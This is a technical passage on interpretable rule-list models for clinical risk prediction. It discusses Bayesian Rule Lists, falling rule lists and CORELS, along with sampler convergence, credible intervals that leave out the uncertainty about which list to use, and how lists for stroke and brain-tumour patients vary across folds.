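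Comparing chains cannot reveal a mode that none of them has visited. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) demonstrates this with a two-mode distribution, where R-hat indicates convergence before any chain has reached the second mode. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example in which four chains are stuck at the same mode. R-hat did not detect the problem, but a test that also used the formula for the target distribution estimated that the chains had missed 88% of that distribution.

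Rule lists allow a simple check of this kind, because the learner can score any list without sampling it. An analyst can take the returned list, replace each of its six antecedents in turn with each of the roughly 2,200 others, and compare about 13,000 scores. This finds every near tie one substitution away, whether or not a sampling chain visited it.

Chains may get stuck less often here than in similar problems. Letham and colleagues argue that lists of pre-mined rules form a much smaller space than decision trees, and Angelino and colleagues agree that samplers for lists are better at escaping poor solutions. In Letham and colleagues' simulations, 20,000 steps were enough for convergence, although each of those data sets had a true list to find. A chain stuck on one of several tied lists does little harm to accuracy, but it matters when someone takes the share of samples containing diabetes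 as the probability that diabetes belongs in the list.

### Falling rule lists

In Wang and Rudin's falling rule lists, the risk never increases from one line to the next. They ensure this by starting with the odds of the outcome on the default line and multiplying them by a factor of at least 1 for each line above it.

The stroke list that Letham and colleagues printed breaks this requirement twice. The risk rises from 15.8% to 16.0% in the middle of the list, and from 4.6% for patients aged 70 or under to 8.7% for the default. Rewording the end of the list as "if over 70, 8.7%, else 4.6%" removes the second rise without changing any patient's prediction. The requirement therefore rules out some ways of ordering and wording a list. It does not help choose between proxies, because the "if A" and "if B" lists both satisfy it, with risk falling from 68% to 12%.

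A falling rule list requires that the proportion of positives never rise from one rule to the next. With few observations, this requirement sometimes excludes a list because of a small difference that is probably due to chance. Chen and Rudin (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, give an example with 19 observations. A rule captures 11 of them, eight of which are positive (73%), and leaves eight, six of which are positive (75%). The requirement excludes this list because the proportion rises from 73% to 75%. Chen and Rudin therefore also propose "softly" falling lists.

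Wang and Rudin search for the most probable falling list by simulated annealing. Each step swaps two rules, replaces one, adds one or removes one. If the new list is more probable, the algorithm always accepts it. Otherwise it accepts the list with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the drop in the log posterior and *T* is a parameter called the temperature. Users normally lower the temperature during the run so that the search accepts less probable lists less often and settles.

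For their hospital readmission list, learned from about 8,000 patients, Wang and Rudin ran the search for 5,000 steps at a constant temperature of 1. At that temperature, if a proposed list is half as probable as the current one, the algorithm accepts it half of the time, even at the end of the run, so the search never settles. The 103 antecedents can form about $10^{16}$ ordered lists of eight rules, the length of the list they printed. The replacement step can swap one proxy for another directly, but any particular swap comes up only about once in 3,000 steps. A second run with another seed could well return a different list, and there would be no way to tell from either run whether it had found the best one.

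Chen and Rudin's own algorithm uses chance differently. It builds many falling lists by adding rules at random, then returns the best of them. It skips many poor choices by using mathematical limits on how good an unfinished list can become, and picks only from rules that could still lead to an improvement.

### What CORELS proves

In symbols, the penalised error that CORELS minimises is

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

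where $\ell(d)$ is the share of errors that list *d* makes on the training patients and *K* is its number of rules. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least 1% of patients to be worth including.

Angelino and colleagues find the minimum by branch and bound. The algorithm builds lists from the top down and records the best score so far. For each unfinished list, it adds the errors made by the existing rules to the penalties for those rules. Later rules can't change the prediction for a patient already captured, so this sum is a lower bound on the score of every list that begins the same way. If this bound is no better than the best score so far, the algorithm discards the unfinished list and all its continuations.

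In the invented data set of 200 patients, the list "if A and B" makes 32 errors and scores 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. Suppose another list starts with a rule that captures 150 patients, 39 of whom had events. The rule has to predict "no", which gives 39 errors, so every list that starts with it has a score of at least 0.195 + 0.01 = 0.205. This is worse than 0.17, so the algorithm discards all of these lists. With 2,200 antecedents, this one comparison rules out about $5 \times 10^{16}$ lists of six rules.

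Other bounds speed up the search. Each rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share $\lambda$ of the patients. When several lists begin with the same antecedents in different orders, the algorithm needs to keep only the best order. Once no candidate lists remain to be examined, the best list found is optimal, and CORELS issues a certificate of optimality. Researchers can then measure how far another learner's list falls short of that optimum.

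Other lists may have the same *R* as the certified one, but CORELS is designed to ignore them. It replaces its current best list only when a new one scores strictly lower, and it discards an unfinished list if its bound equals or exceeds the best score. If only single conditions are allowed, "if A" and "if B" both score 0.18, and CORELS returns whichever it examines first. Which one it examines first depends on the order of the antecedents and on the search strategy, which the user can change. The output is repeatable, but reordering the columns in the data file could change it.

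CORELS doesn't record near ties either. If the best score is 0.1700, the algorithm may score another list at 0.1701 and not save it, or discard that list before completing or scoring it. In Angelino and colleagues' data on reoffending, each training set has 6,217 people, so one person changes the error by only 0.00016. A single prediction could therefore determine which of two lists is certified as optimal. A modified algorithm can save and list all the near ties, but CORELS itself returns only one list.

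The proof also holds only for the chosen objective. CORELS counts a missed stroke and a false alarm equally, so it predicts "yes" only where most of the patients a rule captures had the outcome. Only the top line of the seven in Letham and colleagues' published stroke list has a risk above 50%. Chen and Rudin let the user count a missed case *w* times as heavily as a false alarm, which makes the best cut-off a risk of 1/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 9, any line above 10% counts as high risk, and quite different rules may become worth including.

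### Newer learners and other definitions of "best"

Learners can also measure a list's simplicity differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 method that penalises the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. Suppose two lists make the same errors, the first with three rules of one condition each and the second with two rules of two conditions each. CORELS returns the second list because it has fewer rules, while the 2021 method returns the first because it has three conditions instead of four, and each choice is provably optimal by that method's measure.

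Proving that a list is optimal takes a lot of computation on large data sets. The method in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina, 2024) fits a list to a random sample of the data and guarantees that the list's accuracy is very close to the best possible if a highly accurate list exists. It runs up to 100 times faster than exact methods. Its rules are more similar to those of the optimal list than the rules from fast approximate methods are, but the seed can also affect the result by changing which data are sampled.

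Quick methods are often accurate enough. According to *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), greedy algorithms, which choose the best-looking rule or split one at a time, are often optimal or close to it in cases where the optimum can be computed. A better search may therefore change the rules much more than the accuracy. Some recent learners don't search through ready-made antecedents. The neural rule lists of Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), for example, are trained by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts numerical weights and is also used to train neural networks. This training usually starts from random weights, so it too can produce different rules from one run to the next.

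Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, object to returning one model at a time. If a doctor dislikes a rule in a falling rule list, the analyst has to change the settings and run the learner again in the hope of a better list. Their algorithm, GRAVITree, searches decision trees in which the risk falls along every path, and it needs no pre-mined antecedents. A penalty on branching keeps the trees close to the shape of a rule list. For a given depth, penalty and minimum group size, GRAVITree returns every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best, so the people who will use the model can choose among them.

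## What the credible intervals beside each rule leave out

Bayesian Rule Lists gives a 95% credible interval beside each risk. In the published stroke list, patients over 60 with hemiplegia have a risk of 58.9% (53.8% to 63.8%). If the list is right, the true risk for that rule lies inside the interval with 95% posterior probability. The interval leaves out uncertainty about which list to use, though a doctor could easily read it as the total uncertainty about a patient's risk.

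### From patient counts to an interval

Suppose a line captures $n$ patients, $k$ of whom had the event, and the learner starts by treating every risk $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of these outcomes is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Rescaling this curve so that the area under it is 1 gives the posterior for the risk, which is a Beta distribution:

$$\theta \mid k, n \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1)$$

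Its mean and variance are

$$m = \frac{k+1}{n+2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}.$$

The risk printed on each line is the mean of a distribution, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of that distribution at each end. In the invented list for atrial fibrillation, 20 of the 100 patients with a previous stroke had another one. Their risk follows Beta(21, 81), so the line would read 20.6% (13% to 29%).

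A reader can also estimate how many patients a line captured from its printed interval. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide. The interval for hemiplegia spans 10 percentage points, so the standard deviation is about 2.55 points and the variance about 0.00065. Dividing $m(1-m)$, which is 0.242, by this variance gives about 372 for $n+3$. The line therefore captured about 370 patients, about 220 of whom had a stroke. The same calculation works for every line in the list that Letham and colleagues printed.

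| Line | Printed risk | Implied patients | Implied strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8%) | 370 | 220 |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% (44.8–50.7%) | 1,100 | 530 |
| Transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% (19.5–28.4%) | 350 | 80 |
| Carotid narrowing without infarction | 15.8% (12.2–19.6%) | 370 | 60 |
| Altered consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2%) | 320 | 50 |
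| Age 70 or under | 4.6% (3.9–5.4%) | 3,000 | 140 |
| Default | 8.7% (7.9–9.6%) | 4,200 | 370 |

The implied counts add up to about 9,700 patients and 1,450 strokes. This is close to the roughly 10,070 patients and 1,430 strokes in each training set, given that the printed percentages are rounded.

The top rule applies to every patient who satisfies its antecedent, yet those 370 patients are less than 4% of the training set, below the stated minimum support of 10%. Perhaps the mining program measured support separately among patients with and without a stroke. The 220 strokes under that rule are about 15% of all the strokes, which would meet the minimum.

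### What a wide interval reveals

A rule's credible interval is wider when the rule captures fewer patients. If a fifth of the captured patients had the event, the interval runs from 6% to 52% for 10 patients, from 13% to 29% for 100, and from 18% to 23% for 1,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many patients. Rules far down a list often capture few patients, so their intervals tend to be wide.

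The intervals show which rules have little data behind them and when the data can't distinguish the risks of two rules. In the stroke list, the intervals for carotid narrowing and altered consciousness are almost identical, whereas those for the top two rules don't overlap.

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed reporting the same information as the number of similar patients on which a prediction is effectively based. In one sample of 1,214 heart attack patients, only 28 had arrived in shock. A logistic regression using age and shock gave those 28 effective sample sizes between 22 and 56, so telling them their prediction came from a study of 1,214 patients would be misleading. For a rule list, the effective sample size is roughly the number of patients the line captures. Thomassen and colleagues define it "given that the model is correct", and the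 credible interval depends on the same condition.

### The same data chose the list

The interval is calculated as if the rules had been fixed in advance, but the learner chose them using the same outcomes, and it favours rules that happen to separate those outcomes well. If 100 useless rules each capture 100 patients with a true stroke risk of 14%, the rule with the most strokes will typically have about 23. A learner that picked this rule would print an interval of 16% to 32%, which excludes the true risk.

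The prior in Bayesian Rule Lists protects against this mistake, because the chance excess improves the fit by a factor of 18 at most, far less than an extra rule needs in the stroke data. A rule that gets into the list therefore usually reflects a real difference in risk. The more serious omission is that the intervals take no account of other lists that fit about as well. Letham and colleagues introduce intervals with a list predicting who survived the *Titanic*, which they describe as "possibly one of many such lists".

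Statisticians knew about this problem long before rule lists. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warned that analysts usually select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. One of their examples uses a trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. According to *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006), the most probable model had only 17% of the posterior probability, and a model that other statisticians had chosen earlier had 5%. Intervals calculated within the most probable model would leave out the models that share the other 83%.

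A published comment on Hoeting and colleagues' paper suggests that searching for a model should do little harm when there are tens of thousands of observations and only dozens of predictors. The stroke data are far from meeting that condition because they have thousands of antecedents.

### Within-list and between-list uncertainty

Doubt about a patient's risk has two parts. Within-list uncertainty is the doubt that remains once the list is fixed, and the printed interval measures it. Between-list uncertainty comes from not knowing which list to use. The law of total variance adds them up:

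$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid \mathbf{y}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_d\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid d, \mathbf{y})\big]}_{\text{within lists}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_d\big(\mathrm{E}[\theta \mid d, \mathbf{y}]\big)}_{\text{between lists}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the patient's risk, and both the average and the variance over lists $d$ weight each list by its posterior probability. The within-list term is the average of the lists' individual variances, and the between-list term is the variance of their mean risks.

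Suppose a patient in the invented data set of 200 has feature A but not B, and the lists "if A" and "if B" each have half of the posterior probability.

| | List "if A" | List "if B" |
|---|---|---|
| Line that captures the patient | Rule | Default |
| Patients on that line | 50 | 150 |
| Events on that line | 34 | 18 |
| Posterior for the risk | Beta(35, 17) | Beta(19, 133) |
| Mean | 35/52 = 67.3% | 19/152 = 12.5% |
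| 95% interval | 54% to 79% | 8% to 18% |
| Variance | 0.0042 | 0.0007 |

The within-list variances average 0.0024. The two means are each 27.4 percentage points from their average of 39.9%, so the between-list variance is 0.274², or 0.075. The printed intervals therefore reflect about 3% of the total variance. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) interprets a dominant between-model term, like the one here, as meaning that the choice of model matters more than the variability within each model.

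This can happen even when the posterior isn't evenly split. If the "if A" list had 95% of the probability, the within-list share would still be only 22% of the total. More patients make the omission harder to notice. With 2,000 patients in the same proportions, and a learner restricted to one-rule lists, the within-list share falls to 0.3%. Both printed intervals become much narrower, but the two lists disagree as much as before.

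Readers also can't tell from the interval which patients' uncertainty it understates. The "if A" list gives a risk of 67% (54% to 79%) for everyone with feature A. The "if B" list gives the same risk for the 40 of these patients who also have B, so their interval covers all the uncertainty about which of the two lists to use. For the 10 who have only A, it misses nearly all of that uncertainty. The effective sample size for these 10 patients also depends on the list, at roughly 50 under "if A" and 150 under "if B".

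The omission matters most near a treatment threshold. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) treats an interval as support for a definite decision if it lies entirely above or below the threshold, and as ambiguous if it spans the threshold. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose risk is at least 30%. Both printed intervals for the patient with only A look definite, but they support opposite decisions.

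The average of the two lists, 39.9%, is close to the 40% observed among the 10 patients with only A, but this is partly luck. If two of the 10 patients in each disputed group had had events instead of four, the average would be 37% and the observed rate 20%. Averaging reduces the disagreement between the lists, but it can't add information that neither list contains.

### An interval that includes both

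The sampler has already produced what is needed for a fuller interval. The posterior for a patient's risk is a mixture of the posteriors under the individual lists, and *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies* (2019) points out that such a mixture is easy to sample once there are samples from each model. For rule lists, the steps are:

1. Keep the lists that the chains visited after the discarded first part of the run, including repeats.
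2. In each list, find the line that captures the patient and read off $n$ and $k$.
3. Draw one risk at random from Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$).
4. Sort all the draws and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the patient with only A, this gives an interval of about 8% to 78%. For a patient with both features, it gives 54% to 79%, the same as the printed interval. We can also calculate how much of the uncertainty lies within the lists, by averaging the Beta variances across the sampled lists, and how much comes from differences between them, by taking the variance of the Beta means.

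Percentiles work better here than the usual mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which would run from −15% to 94%. Xiao (2026), in *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression*, also takes percentiles directly from the mixture, for a model that blends several rules to predict a number such as a building's energy use. Xiao did not demonstrate that averaging over sets of rules improved accuracy or calibration over simpler versions of the same model, which is a reason not to assume it would here.

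A single range such as "8% to 78%" can still mislead. It makes 40% look typical for the patient with only A, but a plot of the draws would show two clusters, around 12% and 67%, with almost nothing between them. The observed rate of 40% falls in that gap because each list groups these patients with others whose risk is quite different. More data would narrow the "if A" interval around 68%, which is the average for everyone with feature A but is wrong for both groups on that line.

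If every chain got stuck at "if A", the calculation would return 54% to 79%, and the between-list variance would appear to be zero.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) offers two simple measures of disagreement between models. One is the width of the middle 95% of the risks that refitted models give a patient. The other is the flip rate, the share of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. Across the sampled lists, the flip rate for the patient with only A is about 50% at a threshold of 30%, which is as high as it can be with many lists. Both measures use only each model's single best estimate, so they leave out the uncertainty within each list, which the printed interval describes.

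Few clinical models report even the narrower kind of uncertainty. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that models indicate it, although they don't think doctors should pass it on to every patient by default. For models without a posterior, they suggest refitting on resampled data, and stress that this can include selecting the predictors. Allowing for uncertainty can also change the best estimate. In their prostate cancer example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over its uncertainty gives 4.7%.

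Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, applied the law of total variance to performance scores. They fitted a model of death after a heart attack to 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717 others. Uncertainty about the model accounted for 36% of the variance in its AUC but 78% of the variance in its calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate. Including this uncertainty widened the 95% interval for the slope from 0.91–1.34 to 0.67–1.58. An AUC can therefore look fairly certain while the predicted risks are much less so. These figures cover only uncertainty from limited samples, since Sadatsafavi and colleagues kept the same six predictors throughout.

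### What no posterior over lists includes

Even the combined interval covers only the lists that the learner could build. Letham and colleagues split age at 50, 60, 70 and 80, so a list with a split at 65 has zero posterior probability, however well it might fit the data.

Charlton and colleagues made many such choices before they fitted their brain tumour lists. They tried three ways of dividing age, symptom duration and tumour size into 2 to 12 groups, and compared the results by the accuracy of a Bayesian rule list. The final version has six age groups and separates patients aged 61 from those aged 62. They also grouped 37 types of first symptom into six categories and merged tumour type with tumour grade, which removes a pair of proxies. These decisions are sensible, but another team could reasonably have made different ones. Only repeating the analysis with other choices would show how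 much they matter for a patient.

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a conventional interval can miss. The study used thousands of models to estimate the risk of cancer for the same 100 women with an ovarian tumour. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a woman's estimated risks spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. The average span rose to 46 points with 400 patients and 39 points with 10,000 when the study also varied the modelling method, the definitions of some measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients.

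Some of that spread comes from weaker models, since AUCs in the largest experiment ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some comes from differences between hospitals rather than modelling choices. But every model used the same six predictors, whereas rule lists differ mainly in which predictors they use.

The combined interval also leaves out the decision to use a rule list. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. An ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network both had an AUC of 0.84 and good calibration. At the 2% risk threshold the researchers chose, the logistic regression flagged 69% of the patients without a clot and missed 2% of those with one, while the neural network flagged 25% and missed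 18%.

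## Comparing lists across folds, resamples and repeated runs

The combined interval uses lists that one learner sampled from one set of patients. An analyst can also refit the list several times and compare the results. The comparison measures different things depending on whether the random seed, the patients, or both change between fits.

### What changes from one fit to the next

If the patients stay the same and only the seed changes, every difference between the lists comes from chance in the learner. Letham, Rudin and colleagues, in *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, a working paper from 2013, checked an earlier version of their stroke learner this way. They ran three chains for a million steps, discarded the first half, kept every hundredth list, and counted how often each chain visited each list. With $N_{j\nu}$ for the visits of chain *j*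 to list $\nu$, and $E_\nu$ for the average over the chains, they calculated

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\nu}\sum_{j}\frac{(N_{j\nu}-E_\nu)^2}{E_\nu}.$$

They then generated random tables with the same totals to see how large $\chi^2$ gets when the chains differ only by chance.

Suppose that, in the invented data set of 200 patients, one chain records all 5,000 of its visits at "if A" and the other two record all of theirs at "if B". Then $\chi^2$ is 15,000, against about 2 for chains that differ only by chance. The check therefore detects a problem that R-hat, which the same researchers later applied to the log posterior, can miss. But if there are so many probable lists that none is visited twice, each list adds exactly 2 to $\chi^2$ whichever chain visited it. The random tables then all have the same total as the real one, so the test cannot detect any difference between the chains.

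A learner like CORELS returns the same list each time it runs on the same file with the same settings, so changing the seed won't expose ties. The analyst has to change which patients are in the data. The bootstrap does this by drawing *n* patients at random, with replacement, from the original *n*, so about 63% of the patients appear at least once and many appear more than once. A learner that minimises errors and is limited to one rule with one condition would choose "if A" in about 45% of bootstrap samples from the invented data and "if B" in another 45%, and the two rules would tie in the rest.

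In cross-validation, the patients change from fold to fold. If the learner is randomized, its random draws usually change too, so the two effects are mixed. Running several seeds within each fold separates them, because the differences between those runs show how much of the variation comes from the learner alone.

Folds also understate how much lists would vary between fresh groups of patients, because the training sets overlap. Take a simple average, such as the share of patients who have a stroke, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one patient's outcome. If two training sets of *m* patients have a fraction *s* of their patients in common, the variance of the difference between their averages is

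$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-s)}{m}.$$

The difference between the means of two independent samples of *n* patients has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. In five-fold cross-validation, each training set has 0.8*n* patients and any two share 75% of them, so the typical difference between their means is 56% as large as between independent samples. With ten folds, the overlap rises to 89% and the typical difference falls to 35%. Lists from ten folds will therefore tend to look more alike than lists from five, even if the learner is no more stable.

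Two bootstrap samples differ by the right amount, $2\sigma^2/n$, but each adds new noise to the noise already in the original sample, and the learner treats copies of a patient as separate people. It may therefore keep rules that a fresh sample of the same size would not support.

### Two lists for the same stroke patients

The 2013 learner used the same 12,586 patients and the same antecedents as the 2015 learner. It had a different prior, gave strokes extra weight because they are rare, and returned the single most probable list. Its average AUC over five folds was 0.750, compared with the 2015 learner's 0.756. Each paper prints a list from one of its folds.

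| Line | 2013 list | Risk | 2015 list | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia | 58.0% | Hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder | 46.6% | Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack and hypertension | 23.2% | Transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% |
| 4 | Carotid narrowing without infarction | 16.4% | Carotid narrowing without infarction | 15.8% |
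| 5 | Age 60 or under | 3.7% | Altered consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% |
| 6 | Default | 8.5% | Age 70 or under | 4.6% |
| 7 | | | Default | 8.7% |

A doctor would probably call these the same list with small changes, but their similarity score depends on the measure. The Jaccard index divides the number of antecedents that two lists share by the number that appear in either. These lists share two antecedents out of nine, so their index is 0.22. If the analyst compares single features instead of whole antecedents, and counts age as one feature, the lists share five out of seven and the index rises to 0.71.

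The Jaccard index ignores order. The edit distance, which Letham and colleagues used in their simulations, accounts for order and is four here (three replacements and one removal). The 2013 paper used a stricter measure, the number of positions at which two lists have different rules. Letham and colleagues call it conservative because swapping two rules that no patient can satisfy together changes the count but not the predictions. Inserting one rule at the top of a list also shifts every rule below it out of alignment with the other list.

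These measures don't show how much the predictions differ for individual patients. To find out, the analyst has to apply both lists to the same people and record how often the yes-or-no predictions match, or how far apart the risks are. For a 55-year-old with hemiplegia from a head injury and none of the other listed conditions, the 2013 list gives a stroke risk of 58.0%. The 2015 list gives 4.6%, because the patient is too young for its top rule and matches nothing until "age 70 or under". For a 65-year-old who has had a transient ischaemic attack but doesn't have hypertension, the 2013 list gives 8.5% and the 2015 list gives 23.8%.

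Few patients are likely to be in the first position. The 2013 paper gives the average risk of everyone who reaches each line, 14.5% at the top and 12.5% after the hemiplegia rule. These figures imply that the rule captured about 4.4% of the training patients, or 440 people. The 2015 rule, which was limited to patients over 60, captured about 370. That leaves roughly 70 younger patients with hemiplegia, and the second line of the 2015 list captures any of them who have a cerebrovascular disorder. The working paper also explains that hemiplegia passed a 10% support threshold, despite being so rare, because the researchers mined antecedents separately among patients with and without a stroke.

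### Stability across the stroke folds

The 2013 lists averaged 6.8 lines, with a standard deviation of 0.8, whereas all five lists from 2015 had seven lines. Letham and colleagues report "significant overlap" in the antecedents across the five folds and suggest that their learner may be more stable in practice than decision trees, which are notorious for changing completely after small changes in the data. But they give no figure for the overlap and did not compare the rules of trees fitted to the same folds. The training sets also overlapped, which made similar lists more likely.

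Their AUCs provide better evidence. The table gives the mean AUC over five folds, with the standard deviation in brackets, for all patients and for separate analyses of women and men.

| Patients | Single list | Average over sampled lists | CHADS2 | CART decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (12,586) | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.775 (0.015) | 0.721 (0.014) | 0.704 (0.010) |
| Women (8,368) | 0.747 (0.028) | 0.765 (0.025) | 0.717 (0.018) | 0.704 (0.024) |
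| Men (4,218) | 0.738 (0.027) | 0.778 (0.018) | 0.730 (0.035) | 0.581 (0.111) |

Among the men, CART, a standard greedy tree learner, performed poorly and erratically, while the rule lists' AUCs varied no more than those of the fixed CHADS2 score. This supports the claim about stability only for AUC. The rules themselves may still have changed, because quite different lists can have similar AUCs.

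The column for the average over sampled lists gives indirect evidence that the rules differed. In that column, each patient's risk is the average over all the lists the learner sampled for that fold. If those lists had all ranked the patients the same way, averaging them would not have changed the AUC. It rose by 0.019 for the whole group and 0.040 for the men, so the lists must have ranked some patients differently. The larger gain among the men may mean that lists differ more when there are fewer patients to learn from, but with five folds and standard deviations of about 0.02, the comparison is rough.

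### Ten lists for the brain tumour patients

Charlton and colleagues had far fewer patients, and they print enough lists to compare. Of their 1,018 patients, 575 survived more than a year and 443 did not. They ran five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds, which gives 15 fits for each learner. They print all five Bayesian rule lists and all five falling rule lists from one of the seeds, each learned from about 814 patients. Below, list 1 of each kind is the one in their main text, and lists 2 to 5 follow the order of their appendix.

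The folds differed in their settings as well as their patients, because Charlton and colleagues tuned the learner separately within each training set. The number of antecedents ranged from about 850 to about 2,500. They filled in missing values and divided age into groups only once, before splitting the data, so these steps added no variation between folds and all the lists use the same age groups.

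The five Bayesian lists have 10 to 12 rules each and contain 27 different antecedents in total. Two of these, benign glioma and benign meningioma, are in all five lists, and 16 are in only one. On average, two lists share about five antecedents and have a Jaccard index of 0.30. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 850 antecedents would usually have none in common, so the overlap is far more than chance would produce, and Charlton and colleagues are right that there is "significant overlap in the rules".

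The order of the rules is much less consistent. Lists 4 and 5 have ten rules each and share six antecedents, yet the edit distance between them is ten, the same as if they had no rules in common. Moving a rule to a distant position requires a removal and an addition, so a shared rule in a different place does little to reduce the distance.

The choice of list also affects what a reader would conclude about the disease. List 4 uses neither age nor the patient's condition after surgery. But in the random forest that Charlton and colleagues fitted to the same data, being under 45 and being fully active after surgery were two of the three most influential features.

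The falling lists are more alike, with four or five rules each and an average Jaccard index of 0.55. All five begin with the same rule, which applies to patients with a tumour of uniform cell type and a perfect score for everyday functioning, and end with the same rule before the default. Falling lists 3 and 4 contain the same five rules, with two neighbouring ones swapped.

### One patient in ten lists

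A hypothetical patient is a 70-year-old woman with another illness but no earlier cancer. She has a malignant glioma with a mixture of cell types, and her first symptom was a headache. Her surgeon removed the whole tumour (complete resection). She scores 90 out of 100 on the Karnofsky scale of everyday functioning, and her post-operative status is 0, meaning fully active.

Charlton and colleagues did not trace such a patient, but anyone can do it by reading down their lists. For each list, the table shows the line that applies to her and its printed probability that she will survive more than a year. The falling lists also include the number of patients on each line. For the Bayesian lists, that number can be worked out from the printed probability and its credible interval, as it was for the stroke list.

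| List | Line that captures her | Patients on the line | Survival past one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian 1 | 5: age 68–74 and a comorbidity | 44 | 8.7% |
| Bayesian 2 | 7: age 68–74 and a comorbidity | 41 | 14.0% |
| Bayesian 3 | 4: complete resection and female | 70 | 94.4% |
| Bayesian 4 | 4: complete resection | 95 | 94.8% |
| Bayesian 5 | 6: age 68–74 | 84 | 22.1% |
| Falling 1 | 2: complete resection and no past cancer | 56 | 92.9% |
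| Falling 2 | 4: post-operative status 0 | 124 | 66.1% |
| Falling 3 | 4: complete resection and no past cancer | 26 | 84.6% |
| Falling 4 | 4: complete resection and no past cancer | 24 | 83.3% |
| Falling 5 | 4: post-operative status 0 | 130 | 70.0% |

Three of the Bayesian lists imply that she will probably die within a year, and the other two imply that she will almost certainly survive. A reader who saw only one list could not detect this disagreement from its credible interval, because the three low intervals for survival all end at or below 31.4% and the two high ones begin at or above 88.1%.

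Lists with similar rules can still give her very different predictions. Bayesian lists 1 and 3 share seven of their 16 distinct antecedents, the highest Jaccard index of any pair, but they give her 8.7% and 94.4%. Lists 2 and 5 share only three of 17, as few as any pair, and they give her 14.0% and 22.1%.

She is an extreme case, because her age and other illness count against her while the complete resection counts strongly in her favour. Predictions vary much less between lists for patients whose features all favour survival or all count against it. For a man of 30 with a partly removed benign glioma of mixed cell type, a perfect Karnofsky score and no other illness, the Bayesian lists put the chance of surviving the year between 98.2% and 98.5%, and the falling lists put it between 86.4% and 93.4%. For a man of 78 with an untreated malignant glioma of mixed cell type, confusion as the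 first symptom and a Karnofsky score of 70 or below, the Bayesian lists give 5.2% to 12.5% and the falling lists give 25.6% to 30.3%.

### Whose outcomes the prediction describes

The training patients who matched a line are the reference group for any later patient who is matched to it. The 70-year-old woman could belong to several reference groups, and each list assigns her to the group for the first line she matches.

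Bayesian lists 1, 3 and 5 all contain a rule for patients of her age and a rule for complete resection. She gets a low figure from lists 1 and 5, where the age rule comes first, and a high one from list 3, where the resection rule does. List 2 has no rule for complete resection, and list 4 has none for age. Order also matters within list 4. Its last rule before the default gives women with a comorbidity an 11.4% chance of survival. She satisfies that rule too, and it would have determined her prediction if the resection rule were not six lines above it.

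Rules higher in the list also change who is in a reference group. In Bayesian lists 3 and 4, the resection rule comes before the rule for benign meningioma, a tumour that surgery often cures. Her reference group in those lists can therefore include people who had benign tumours completely removed, so 94% is a doubtful guide for someone with a malignant glioma.

The falling lists contain a clearer example, because three of them capture her with the same antecedent, complete resection without past cancer. In falling list 1, this rule comes second, and 92.9% of the 56 patients it captures survived the year. In falling lists 3 and 4, it comes after the rules for benign meningioma and for younger patients without past cancer, so it captures only 26 and 24 patients, with survival rates of 84.6% and 83.3%. Some of that difference may be chance, since one more death among 24 patients lowers the rate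 by about four points.

Benign tumours alone do not explain the high survival rate after complete resection. In Bayesian list 1, the resection line comes after the lines for benign meningioma and benign glioma, and its survival rate is still 94.5%. But that line also comes after the rule for patients aged 68 to 74 with a comorbidity, so it describes patients without her main disadvantage. No list gives the survival rate for older patients with a comorbidity after complete resection of a malignant glioma.

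The data are hardly sufficient to estimate that rate. About 16% of the patients had a complete resection, 17% were aged 68 to 74, 48% had a comorbidity, 47% had a malignant glioma and half were women. If these features were independent, only about three of the 1,018 patients would have all five. Narrowing the reference group to people more like her would leave too few for a reliable rate, while the larger groups in the lists give precise rates for people who differ from her in important ways.

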